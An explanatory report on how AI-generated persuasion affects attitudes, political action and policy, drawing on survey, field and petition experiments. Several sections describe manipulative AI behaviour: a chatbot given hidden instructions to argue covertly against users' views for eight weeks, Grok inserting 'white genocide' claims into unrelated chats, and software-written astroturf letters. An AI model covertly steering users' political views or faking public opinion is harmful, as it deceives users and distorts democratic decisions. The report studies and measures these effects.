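# Measuring the Policy Effects of AI-Generated Persuasion

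## What is a policy effect of persuasion, and how can it differ from belief change?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots and other software built on large language models, to change what people think or do. Political examples include a chatbot arguing with a voter about immigration, a company using software to write thousands of differently worded letters to a regulator, and a lobbyist drafting a briefing with a model's help. Researchers have run many experiments on AI persuasion in the past few years, and nearly all measure belief change, meaning a shift in what people say they think, usually in a survey. When the belief is a view on a policy or a candidate, this is usually called attitude change.

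Much of the public worry about AI-generated persuasion goes beyond belief change to who holds office and which laws and rules result. A policy effect is the difference between what an institution, such as a parliament, city council or regulatory agency, did and what it would have done without the persuasion. Belief change can be a step towards a policy effect, but persuasion can also affect policy without it.

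### The difference a campaign makes

Let Y stand for an institution's decision. Y(1) is the decision it makes if a persuasion campaign takes place, and Y(0) is the decision it makes if none does. Then:

policy effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose Y equals 1 if a city council adopts a ban and 0 if it does not. A campaign's effect is Y with the campaign minus Y without it. The effect is 1 if the campaign caused the ban, −1 if it prevented the ban, and 0 if the council would have made the same decision anyway. For a budget, the effect is an amount of money. This notation is standard in statistics, and *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from the governance research network EGAP, applies it to causes of every kind. Only one of the two decisions happens, so researchers must estimate the other, called the counterfactual. They usually do this by averaging over many cases. For example,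 if 200 councils are randomly assigned to face a campaign or not, researchers can estimate the average effect by taking the share of councils with a campaign that adopt the ban and subtracting the share of councils without one that do.

A policy effect is measured against what would have happened without the persuasion, which casual talk about influence often confuses with the status quo. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, pointed out that a group which fails to move a decision its way may still have prevented a worse one, because other groups were pushing in the opposite direction. In that case the policy effect can be large even though the law doesn't change. The reverse mistake is to credit a campaign with every victory. *Policy Influence*, a study of how US agencies write regulations, separates success (a group gets the result it wanted) from influence (the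 group caused that result), and raises the possibility that groups decide whether to mobilise the public partly by how likely they already are to win. Policy effects are also slightly broader than influence in Dür's sense, which ties the outcome to what the actor wanted, because they include the results of a campaign that provokes a backlash.

With AI, "without the persuasion" could mean either no campaign at all or the same campaign with human copywriters. If the sponsor would otherwise have hired copywriters, the campaign may have decided the vote even though AI only made it cheaper. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, made the second comparison. They estimated that persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaign methods, and judged the ordinary methods much easier to scale at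 that time. By those estimates, AI lowered the cost of something campaigns could already do.

### Control groups, percentage points and standard deviations

Suppose a city is debating a ban on petrol leaf blowers. A researcher randomly assigns 20,000 residents to two equal groups. The treatment group receives a link to a chatbot that argues for the ban, and the control group receives a link to one that discusses recipes. A month later, 4,300 people in the treatment group (43%) favour the ban, compared with 4,000 in the control group (40%). Because the groups were assigned at random, the control group shows roughly what the treatment group would have thought without the argument.

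The difference is 3 percentage points, which is also a 7.5% increase, because 3 is 7.5% of 40. Journalists sometimes report whichever figure sounds bigger. Chance alone can produce small gaps between groups, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. Here it runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points.

Suppose that only 3,000 of the 10,000 people in the treatment group opened the link. The 3 points are then an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to receive persuasion, whether or not people received it. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About* illustrates the idea with a health agency that posts cards recommending aspirin for headaches but cannot make anyone take it. If the link had no effect on people who didn't open it, the effect on those who did was 3 divided by 0.3, or 10 points. Both numbers are correct,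 but a campaign planner who must pay to reach the whole city needs the 3-point figure.

The survey also asked residents to rate the ban from 0 to 100. A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out such ratings are. If the SD is 25 and the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within 25 points of the average. The treatment group averages 49 and the control group 47, a gap of 2 points, or 0.08 SD. Dividing the gap by the SD lets researchers compare this result with one from a study that used a different scale, such as a five-point one.

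*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot discreetly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Assignment to that chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was about 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. The average includes the 40% of assigned participants with whom the chatbot never raised the subject. For those it did argue with, the estimated shift was 0.068 SD. One openly persuasive conversation, of the kind survey experiments use, moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points.

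None of this measures a policy effect, and adding more residents to the leaf-blower study would not help. Both groups live under the same council, and its decision on leaf blowers applies to all 20,000 people, so comparing the groups cannot show how the chatbot affected that decision. To measure that effect, the researcher would have to assign the campaign to some cities and withhold it from others.

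### Routes from a message to a law

The most familiar way for persuasion to affect policy is through elections. A message changes enough voters' minds to change who wins some seats, and the new majority passes a policy the old one would not have. A campaign's effect can weaken at every step, starting with the first, because voters must receive a message before they can accept it.

A message can also get people who already agree with it to vote, donate, sign a petition or phone an official's office, without changing their minds. Political scientists call this mobilisation and distinguish it from persuasion in the narrow sense. The two may require different techniques. In petition experiments, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between a chatbot's effects on attitudes and its effects on signing.

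Perceived opinion, meaning what officials believe the public thinks, often differs from actual opinion. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior congressional aides and found that they misjudged their constituents on all five issues tested. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, found errors of more than 20 percentage points among state politicians on issues such as gun control, and suspected that the people who contact politicians are a skewed sample. Offices judge opinion partly by letters and calls, although *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, adds that congressional offices also seek out opinions themselves. Anyone who can easily produce letters can therefore try to change perceived opinion without changing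 actual opinion. Astroturfing, an organised campaign presented as spontaneous public opinion, used to depend on templates, and the identical wording exposed it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a newer practice, "cyborg propaganda", in which software writes a different text for each of many real account holders to post.

The press may take up an issue because a campaign has made it look widely debated. This is agenda-setting, which affects which issues get attention rather than which side people take. Politicians may adopt the campaign's position and pass it on as an elite cue, a signal that followers and colleagues rely on when they have not studied the question themselves.

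Finally, a message can persuade an official directly. For example, a regulator might read a well-argued technical comment and change a clause, or a legislative aide might ask a chatbot what a bill would do and believe the answer. Of all the routes, this one requires persuading the fewest people, possibly only one.

In practice, the routes connect. *Policy Influence* describes an example from American rulemaking, in which agencies propose a regulation, invite public comments and then issue a final version. A pressure campaign may sway the agency directly, or it may prompt members of Congress to contact the agency.

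### When opinion and policy come apart

In the leaf blower example, suppose the campaign reaches the whole city and raises support for the ban from 46% to 52%, a new majority. Six of the nine council members dislike the ban and hold safe seats, and the next election is three years away. The council votes the ban down 6–3, as it would have without the campaign. The belief change is 6 percentage points, and the policy effect as of that vote is zero. The new majority might matter in three years, if it lasts, so any statement of a policy effect needs a date.

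In a second invented case, a regional board of eleven members is about to adopt a rule that phases out old wood stoves. Surveys put public support at 60% both before and after a campaign against the rule. In the campaign, a manufacturers' group asks 15,000 people who already oppose the rule to press a button, and software writes and sends the board a distinct letter for each. The board members have not seen the surveys and conclude that the region is against them. Two of them switch sides, though they still think the rule is a good one, and it fails 5–6 instead of passing 7–4. Because nobody's opinion of the rule has changed, evaluators who surveyed the public would conclude that the campaign had no effect. In a similar real case in 2025, an air-quality board in Southern California rejected rules on gas appliances after receiving a large number of AI-assisted comments, though the sequence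 alone does not show that the comments decided the vote.

Multiplying a campaign's effect on support by the effect of support on a law's chance of passing does not reliably give the campaign's policy effect. EGAP warns that A may cause B on average, and B may cause C on average, without A causing C at all. Suppose half the seats in a legislature are safe and half are marginal, and only members in marginal seats adjust their votes to opinion. A campaign raises support by 6 points in the safe seats and not at all in the marginal ones. Average support rises by 3 points, and opinion does affect votes on average, yet no member votes differently because support rose only in seats whose members don't respond to it. Multiplication would also miss the policy effect in the wood-stove case, where support did not change.

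### Institutional outcomes that researchers can count

Institutions leave records, and many of the things they do are countable.

| Outcome | What researchers can count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Bills on a subject, with dates and sponsors | Most bills go no further |
| Hearings | Number of hearings and who testified | Which side gained from the attention |
| Votes | Each member's recorded vote, and the margin | Bills that leaders never bring to a vote |
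| Rule text | Changes between a draft regulation and the final one | Concessions made before the draft appeared |
| Delays | Days from proposal to decision | Whether pressure or plain workload caused the delay |
| Budgets | Sums requested, approved and spent | Other causes moving the same sums |

A campaign can affect one stage of the policy process without affecting the next. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) studied the American environmental movement and found strong signs that it spurred Congress to take up environmental issues, but no evidence that its activities directly affected the passage of environmental laws. Whether the movement "had an effect" therefore depends on which stage is measured. Some scholars deliberately focus on the early stages, as Walgrave and Vliegenthart do in *The complex agenda setting power of protest*, where they treat a movement's impact as its effect on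 which issues political actors deal with.

Measuring only the later rows can also miss influence that occurred in the early ones. Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no influence, when they had shaped the text before the European Commission proposed it. Counting votes on the directive would miss this influence.

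AI also makes some counts of legislative activity harder to interpret. Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, relayed a Politico report that error-ridden AI-generated bills were overwhelming the lawyers who draft legislation for the US House of Representatives. By making drafting easier, AI can increase the number of bills and lengthen delays without anyone being persuaded, so a researcher would be wrong to treat either number as a sign of successful persuasion.

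### Why most studies stop at beliefs

Although these records exist, AI laboratories and academics have mostly measured survey answers, for practical and mostly good reasons. Survey answers used this way are a surrogate outcome, an easily measured result that takes the place of the one that matters. A drug trial, for example, may track blood pressure instead of heart attacks.

Cost is the most obvious reason studies measure attitudes rather than institutional outcomes. A survey company can supply thousands of respondents who will talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and answer questions before and after. Chen and colleagues recruited 10,417 people for two experiments this way. Velez and colleagues wanted conditions closer to ordinary life, so they had to build their own chatbot service and pay people to use it for three months, but they still measured attitudes at the end. To measure an institutional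 outcome, they would also have needed a live bill and been willing to interfere with it.

Speed also matters because a regulation can take years to move from draft to final text, and developers replace their models much faster. Chen and colleagues, for example, switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet between their first and second experiments. A laboratory that must decide this month whether a model is safe to release cannot wait for a legislature to act.

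Sample size is the hardest limit, because no budget removes it. Take an outcome that happens about half the time, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, which are the customary standards. Each group then needs roughly

n ≈ 4 / d²

units, where d is the effect written as a proportion. An effect of 10 percentage points (d = 0.10) takes about 400 people per group, an afternoon's work for a survey company. An effect of 1 point takes about 40,000. But the United States has only fifty state legislatures. With 25 in each group, a researcher could reliably detect a campaign only if it changed the chance of passage by nearly 40 points, and hardly any real campaign is that powerful. Studies of rulemaking meet the same wall. *Policy Influence* reviews the two published attempts to link mass comment campaigns, in which one sponsor organises many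 similar messages to an agency, with what the agency then did: one covered nine rules and the other 22.

Researchers can find more units by counting legislators instead of legislatures. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. But members of one chamber talk to each other, so a message sent to one may reach a colleague in the control group. Statisticians call an effect on people who were not targeted a spillover.

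## How far does AI shift opinions in surveys and in ordinary use?

Survey experiments measure fairly well how far one conversation with a chatbot shifts a person's opinions, though they can't show what a council or legislature will do. In the newest studies, a conversation shifts opinions more than a campaign advertisement does, and part of the effect lasts at least a month. It is much less certain how often people have such conversations when they aren't paid to.

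### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest study so far, which comprised three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved average agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

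Those are points on an agreement scale, so a 12-point shift doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 still opposes the policy. When the researchers re-surveyed some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Developers' changes to a model after that initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a persuasion filter. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. The filter raised a small,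 freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI doesn't require the resources of a leading laboratory.

Personalisation, which worries many commentators, had little effect; giving the model information about the user added 0.4 points on average. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was instructed only to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

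Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments on real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. Americans who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Donald Trump was 2.2 points. The gaps were larger in Canada (8.4 and 9.8 points) and Poland (9.5 and 6.3), perhaps because fewer voters there had fixed views of the candidates. All these figures compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either chatbot alone. Support for Harris rose 2.1 points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose 1.4 points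 after conversations with the pro-Trump one.

Some of the American effect was mobilisation. The chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among the other side's supporters, while their own candidate's supporters became slightly more likely to say they would vote. Stated intentions do not always become votes, and according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

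### Newer models, and a dispute about facts

Advertisements are a useful comparison because campaigns already buy them in bulk. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 participants, and found the chatbots more persuasive. A conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 and 5.9 points, although because of a technical fault the 5.9 came from an earlier study and was adjusted to fit the new sample. These figures are changes in the share of people who supported each policy, unlike the scale points in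 the British study.

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to better models, which may be right, but the instructions changed too. In the 2025 study, the chatbot's instructions drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers and were to listen actively, build rapport and acknowledge emotions. In the 2026 study, the instructions were simply to persuade, or to persuade with information, and the typical chatbot wrote more than twice as many words. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a canvassing style made models significantly less persuasive than a bare instruction did, so some of the apparent progress could come from the change in instructions.

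The two teams disagree about whether telling a chatbot to use facts makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this was the best tactic. In the 2026 study, it helped some models and hurt others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17 points to 20, while OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 20 to 11. Lin and colleagues instead forbade the chatbot to use facts, which in Canada cut the shift towards the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, from 7.2 points to 2.5. These results are compatible if chatbots need some evidence to be persuasive, but a capable model already supplies enough and argues worse when told to supply more. Chen, Kalla and Le note that a ban on facts may also simply make a chatbot worse at conversation.

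The first experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. The conversations were in writing, where a model's speed and recall matter most, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a good canvasser talking to voters in person.

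### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists distrusted large effects from experiments long before chatbots existed. In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments found more attitude change than surveys of the public did. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found minimal persuasive effects. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements, which had small effects regardless of context, message, sender or audience. Both studies support the "small effects" view of campaigns, which dates to research on American voters in the 1940s.

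Chen and colleagues' framework helps explain how a chatbot can be very persuasive in a survey and still matter little in an election. It builds on the political scientist John Zaller's account of public opinion, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. A survey experiment guarantees the first step because researchers pay participants for their attention. Outside a survey, a campaign has to attract that attention itself.

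To test how hard it is to get people to talk with a political chatbot, Chen and colleagues advertised one on Meta's platforms. One version of the ad offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Reach and acceptance combine by multiplication:

shift in the electorate = share of voters reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

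The openly persuasive conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved support by 21 percentage points. If 2% of voters had an equally effective conversation and the full effect lasted, support across the electorate would move by 0.02 × 21, or 0.42 points. In a city with a million voters, that is a net gain of 4,200 supporters. But the effect would probably fade. In the earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, a gain of about 13 points shrank to about 5 within five weeks, so a little under 40% of it remained, close to the British figure.

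| Scenario | Voters reached | Effect on those reached | Share that lasts | Shift in the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fading | 2% | 21 points | 100% | 0.42 points |
| Fading over a month | 2% | 21 points | 40% | 0.17 points |
| Fading, with the reach of the paid Meta advertisement | 0.9% | 21 points | 40% | 0.08 points |
| Fading, with every voter reached | 100% | 21 points | 40% | 8.4 points |

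The last row is unrealistic, but it shows why reach matters so much. In the second row, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would add 0.17 points, as would getting another 2% of voters to talk to it.

The calculation probably overestimates the campaign's effect. In the experiment that produced the 21-point figure, the chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, whereas a campaign with one message would also reach people who already agree with it. Volunteers may also be harder to persuade than paid participants. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through the Meta advertisements. However, the formula could also underestimate the effect, because it ignores people repeating the chatbot's arguments to friends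 and assumes that each person has only one conversation with it.

The same framework underlies the estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary advertising. That comparison depends heavily on how much the advertising effect is discounted for real viewers' inattention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's survey effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation used the lowest answer, 1%, and applied no such discount to chatbots. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

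### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot could reach all of its existing users at once by changing the chatbot's hidden instructions. Something like this seemed to happen in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed quickly. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a subtler attempt would achieve.

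They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image tools, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. For four weeks these people used the service for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that it would become familiar. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

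- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to slip in only a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, when the conversation touched on jobs, taxes, poverty or a similar topic. The researchers chose this subject to give persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and everyday conversations offer many opportunities to mention it. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

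Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page for all three groups. That raised the figure to 60% by the end of the study. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

The covert campaign's effect was 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so a large effect on this measure is unlikely. The yes-or-no version of the question gives a much less precise estimate of 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, compared with 17 to 25 for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

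Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received the argument, the covert effect (0.068 SD) was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. More exposure also did not seem to increase persuasion. The researchers ranked participants by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations would have offered. The top third went on to receive more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

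The covert messages were weak, since the sentences that named basic income totalled only 54 words in a typical covert conversation, whereas the chatbot wrote 212 words in a typical open one. Covert instructions could work when the subject was certain to come up. In a pilot during the fourth week or earlier, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot similarly instructed to present it favourably. Participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of the shift remained three weeks later.

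Timing also favors the open conversation in this comparison, because participants answered the survey right after it, while many in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40% of its initial size, as in the British study, it would be about 0.14 SD, which is still four times the average covert effect but no longer ten times. The covert group may show the same fading. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was 0.14 SD. These people were not a random subset, so the figure is only suggestive.

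### Whether users would notice

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion is bad for business because users who sense it may leave. The covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, by about 0.12 SD on each question. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Persuasion was far more noticeable in the open conversation, which participants rated 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade than a conversation about autumn.

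The evidence for a commercial penalty is weak, though. The covert group reported about as much trust in the chatbot as everyone else and sent about as many messages. Differences in willingness to continue were around a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers were paying people to stay, so some who would otherwise have left may have continued. A company might well accept a penalty of this size if it cared enough about the policy. Outside auditors may be a stronger deterrent, since they can send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers change.

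Other features of the experiment may have made its effect larger or smaller than what a determined company could achieve. The subject was unusually easy to raise and opinions on it were unusually easy to change, so a similar effort on abortion or a presidential race would probably achieve less. Without payments and news prompts, users would have come across the argument less often. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. They didn't train a model for persuasion, which was effective in the British study, or give it slanted sources. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. They had also used the chatbot for only a month, whereas some people have used theirs for years. The team cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was very small, so nobody knows how long the covert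 effect lasts.

A small effect per user can add up if it reaches users automatically. The estimated 1-point shift is an intention-to-treat effect, so it applies to the chatbot's whole user base. If half of all voters used one chatbot with such an instruction, the estimate would imply a shift of 0.5 points, slightly more than the 0.42 points from open conversations with 2% of voters. The true figure could be zero. Most chatbots have far fewer users. Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed American adults with the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026 and found that between 3.0% and 4.4% had used Claude in the past week. The implied shift for a service of that size is about 0.04 points. Whether shifts this small can decide a vote depends on how close it is.

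### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

A chatbot has the best chance of shifting a user's political opinions when the user brings up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from a week in late September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

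The reach term in the formula is based on the number of people who discussed the election, which can't be worked out from conversation counts alone. If 1,000 users each hold 20 conversations a week and 0.51% of those conversations concern the election, that makes 102 conversations. If a different person held each one, 10% of users discussed the election that week. If a few enthusiasts held nearly all of them, the figure could be 1%. Over a whole campaign, the share of users who have raised the subject at least once can only rise.

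Political use also rises as elections approach. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. This category was narrower than the one behind Anthropic's 5.75% figure. The analysis compared the eight states with enough data that held primaries in May with 22 states whose primaries came later, and found that the approaching vote raised the political share by about 20%. On Election Day in November, more than 5% of American conversations were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

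Most of those users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be hard to persuade, because they tend to be the most politically engaged. That may not hold for an engaged voter who has never heard of either candidate for county judge and asks a chatbot which to choose. The experiments on covert and open persuasion assigned people a subject and a side, so they don't show how much a slanted answer would influence someone who came looking for advice.

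## Do shifts in attitude predict political action?

A change in public opinion usually affects an institution only once people act on it, by voting, giving money, signing a petition or writing to an official. Researchers who rank chatbots by their effect on attitudes implicitly assume that the ones that change the most minds also prompt the most action. This was not the case in the petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026. The correlation behind that finding is too imprecise to be strong evidence, but other results from the same experiments support the same conclusion.

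### Signing real petitions

The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, the first in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and child poverty. Participants rated their support for their assigned petition on a seven-point scale. Most then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model, which had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth were in a control group and talked with a model about something neutral, such as recycling.

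Afterwards everyone rated the petition again and had a chance to sign it. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a first and last name and an email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicking a button. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also led participants to give the organisation about 8p more of their study bonus. On a more tedious task, in which each click raised 3p for the organisation, participants who had talked with the persuasive model made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100. That difference was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. A chatbot's influence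 may fall as the action takes more effort, but one clicking task can't establish that.

To see whether attitudes predicted signing, the researchers checked whether the versions of the conversation that raised support most also raised signing most. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, ranging from factual argument to emotional appeals. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

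Giving people facts about the issue was more effective at changing their attitudes than at getting them to sign. In the first experiment, models instructed to give facts raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for models given a variety of other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, factual argument was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it was the worst for signing. It added 16.2 points, while a strategy that let the model combine all the approaches added 23.7.

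An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. The first effect is persuasion and the second is mobilisation. Suppose half the people in a town of 1,000 want to save its library, and there is a petition to save it. One chatbot wins over 100 opponents, of whom 10 sign. Another changes nobody's mind but gets 100 existing supporters to sign. A survey would show a 10-point gain in support from the first chatbot and none from the second, although the second collected ten times as many signatures.

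### How much the missing correlation shows

Thousands of people took part, but the correlations are based on only 15 data points in the first experiment and eight in the second. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are therefore very wide, from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79 respectively. Pooling the two experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data are consistent with both no relationship and a moderately strong one.

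Noise in the individual estimates makes a real correlation look weaker. In the first experiment, each version of the conversation had only about 430 participants, so chance would typically move its estimated effect on signing by around 2 points in either direction. In the second, a test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a statistic of 22.4. Equally effective strategies would give 7 on average, which implies that chance accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the strategies' estimated effects. That much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.4, even if attitudes were measured perfectly.

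There was also little variation to predict, since all eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points. Attitudes may be a better guide when the persuaders differ more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had to type their side of the conversation. The AI moved attitudes by about 13 points and the canvassers by about 7. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, and the canvassers by 7p. The persuader that moved attitudes more was therefore also the better fundraiser, but the two tests did not compare quite the same persuaders, because the AI had instructions written specially for fundraising in the second.

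The petition experiments therefore give reason to doubt that attitude surveys are a good way to choose between chatbots of similar strength. These experiments don't show that attitudes are irrelevant to action, and someone who opposes a petition is presumably unlikely to sign it.

### When a surrogate outcome is reliable

Medical researchers have relied on surrogate outcomes for decades, and in 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for them. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

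P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Here Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the real outcome. The equation means that once we know someone's surrogate result, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their real outcome.

In the petition experiments, Z is the kind of conversation, S is the rating of the petition afterwards, and Y is whether the person signed. Prentice's criterion requires that two people who both rate the petition 6 out of 7 be equally likely to sign, even if one talked with the persuasive model and the other with the neutral one.

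The averages suggest that increased support did not produce most of the extra signatures. In the second experiment, the conversations raised support for the petition by 0.15 SD and signing by 19.7 percentage points. If increased support explained the whole effect on signing and the relationship were linear, a 1 SD increase in support would raise signing by about 131 percentage points, which is impossible. A sharp threshold in the relationship could make the numbers less implausible. But the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, so a change of mind probably doesn't explain most of them. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether this pattern arose because supporters had no room left to move up the scale, and concluded that it did not. The pattern is better evidence against using attitudes to predict action than the missing correlation, because it draws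 on nearly 10,000 responses instead of eight data points.

A treatment can even improve a surrogate while making the outcome worse, although a better surrogate generally goes with a better outcome. Irregular heartbeats are associated with death from heart disease, so doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress them. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, researchers stopped a 1,498-patient trial of two such drugs early because patients taking them were 2.5 times as likely to die as those taking a placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses a drug of this kind to illustrate the problem, which is known as the "surrogate paradox".

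Cao and Athey (2024) found something similar, without AI, in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*. They surveyed about 14,000 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2022 midterms and had a randomly chosen half read that both parties oversee the electoral process. The share who fully trusted the results rose by about 5 percentage points, but official records showed that turnout fell by 1.4 points. A researcher with only the survey might have expected turnout to rise, because higher trust goes with higher turnout across countries.

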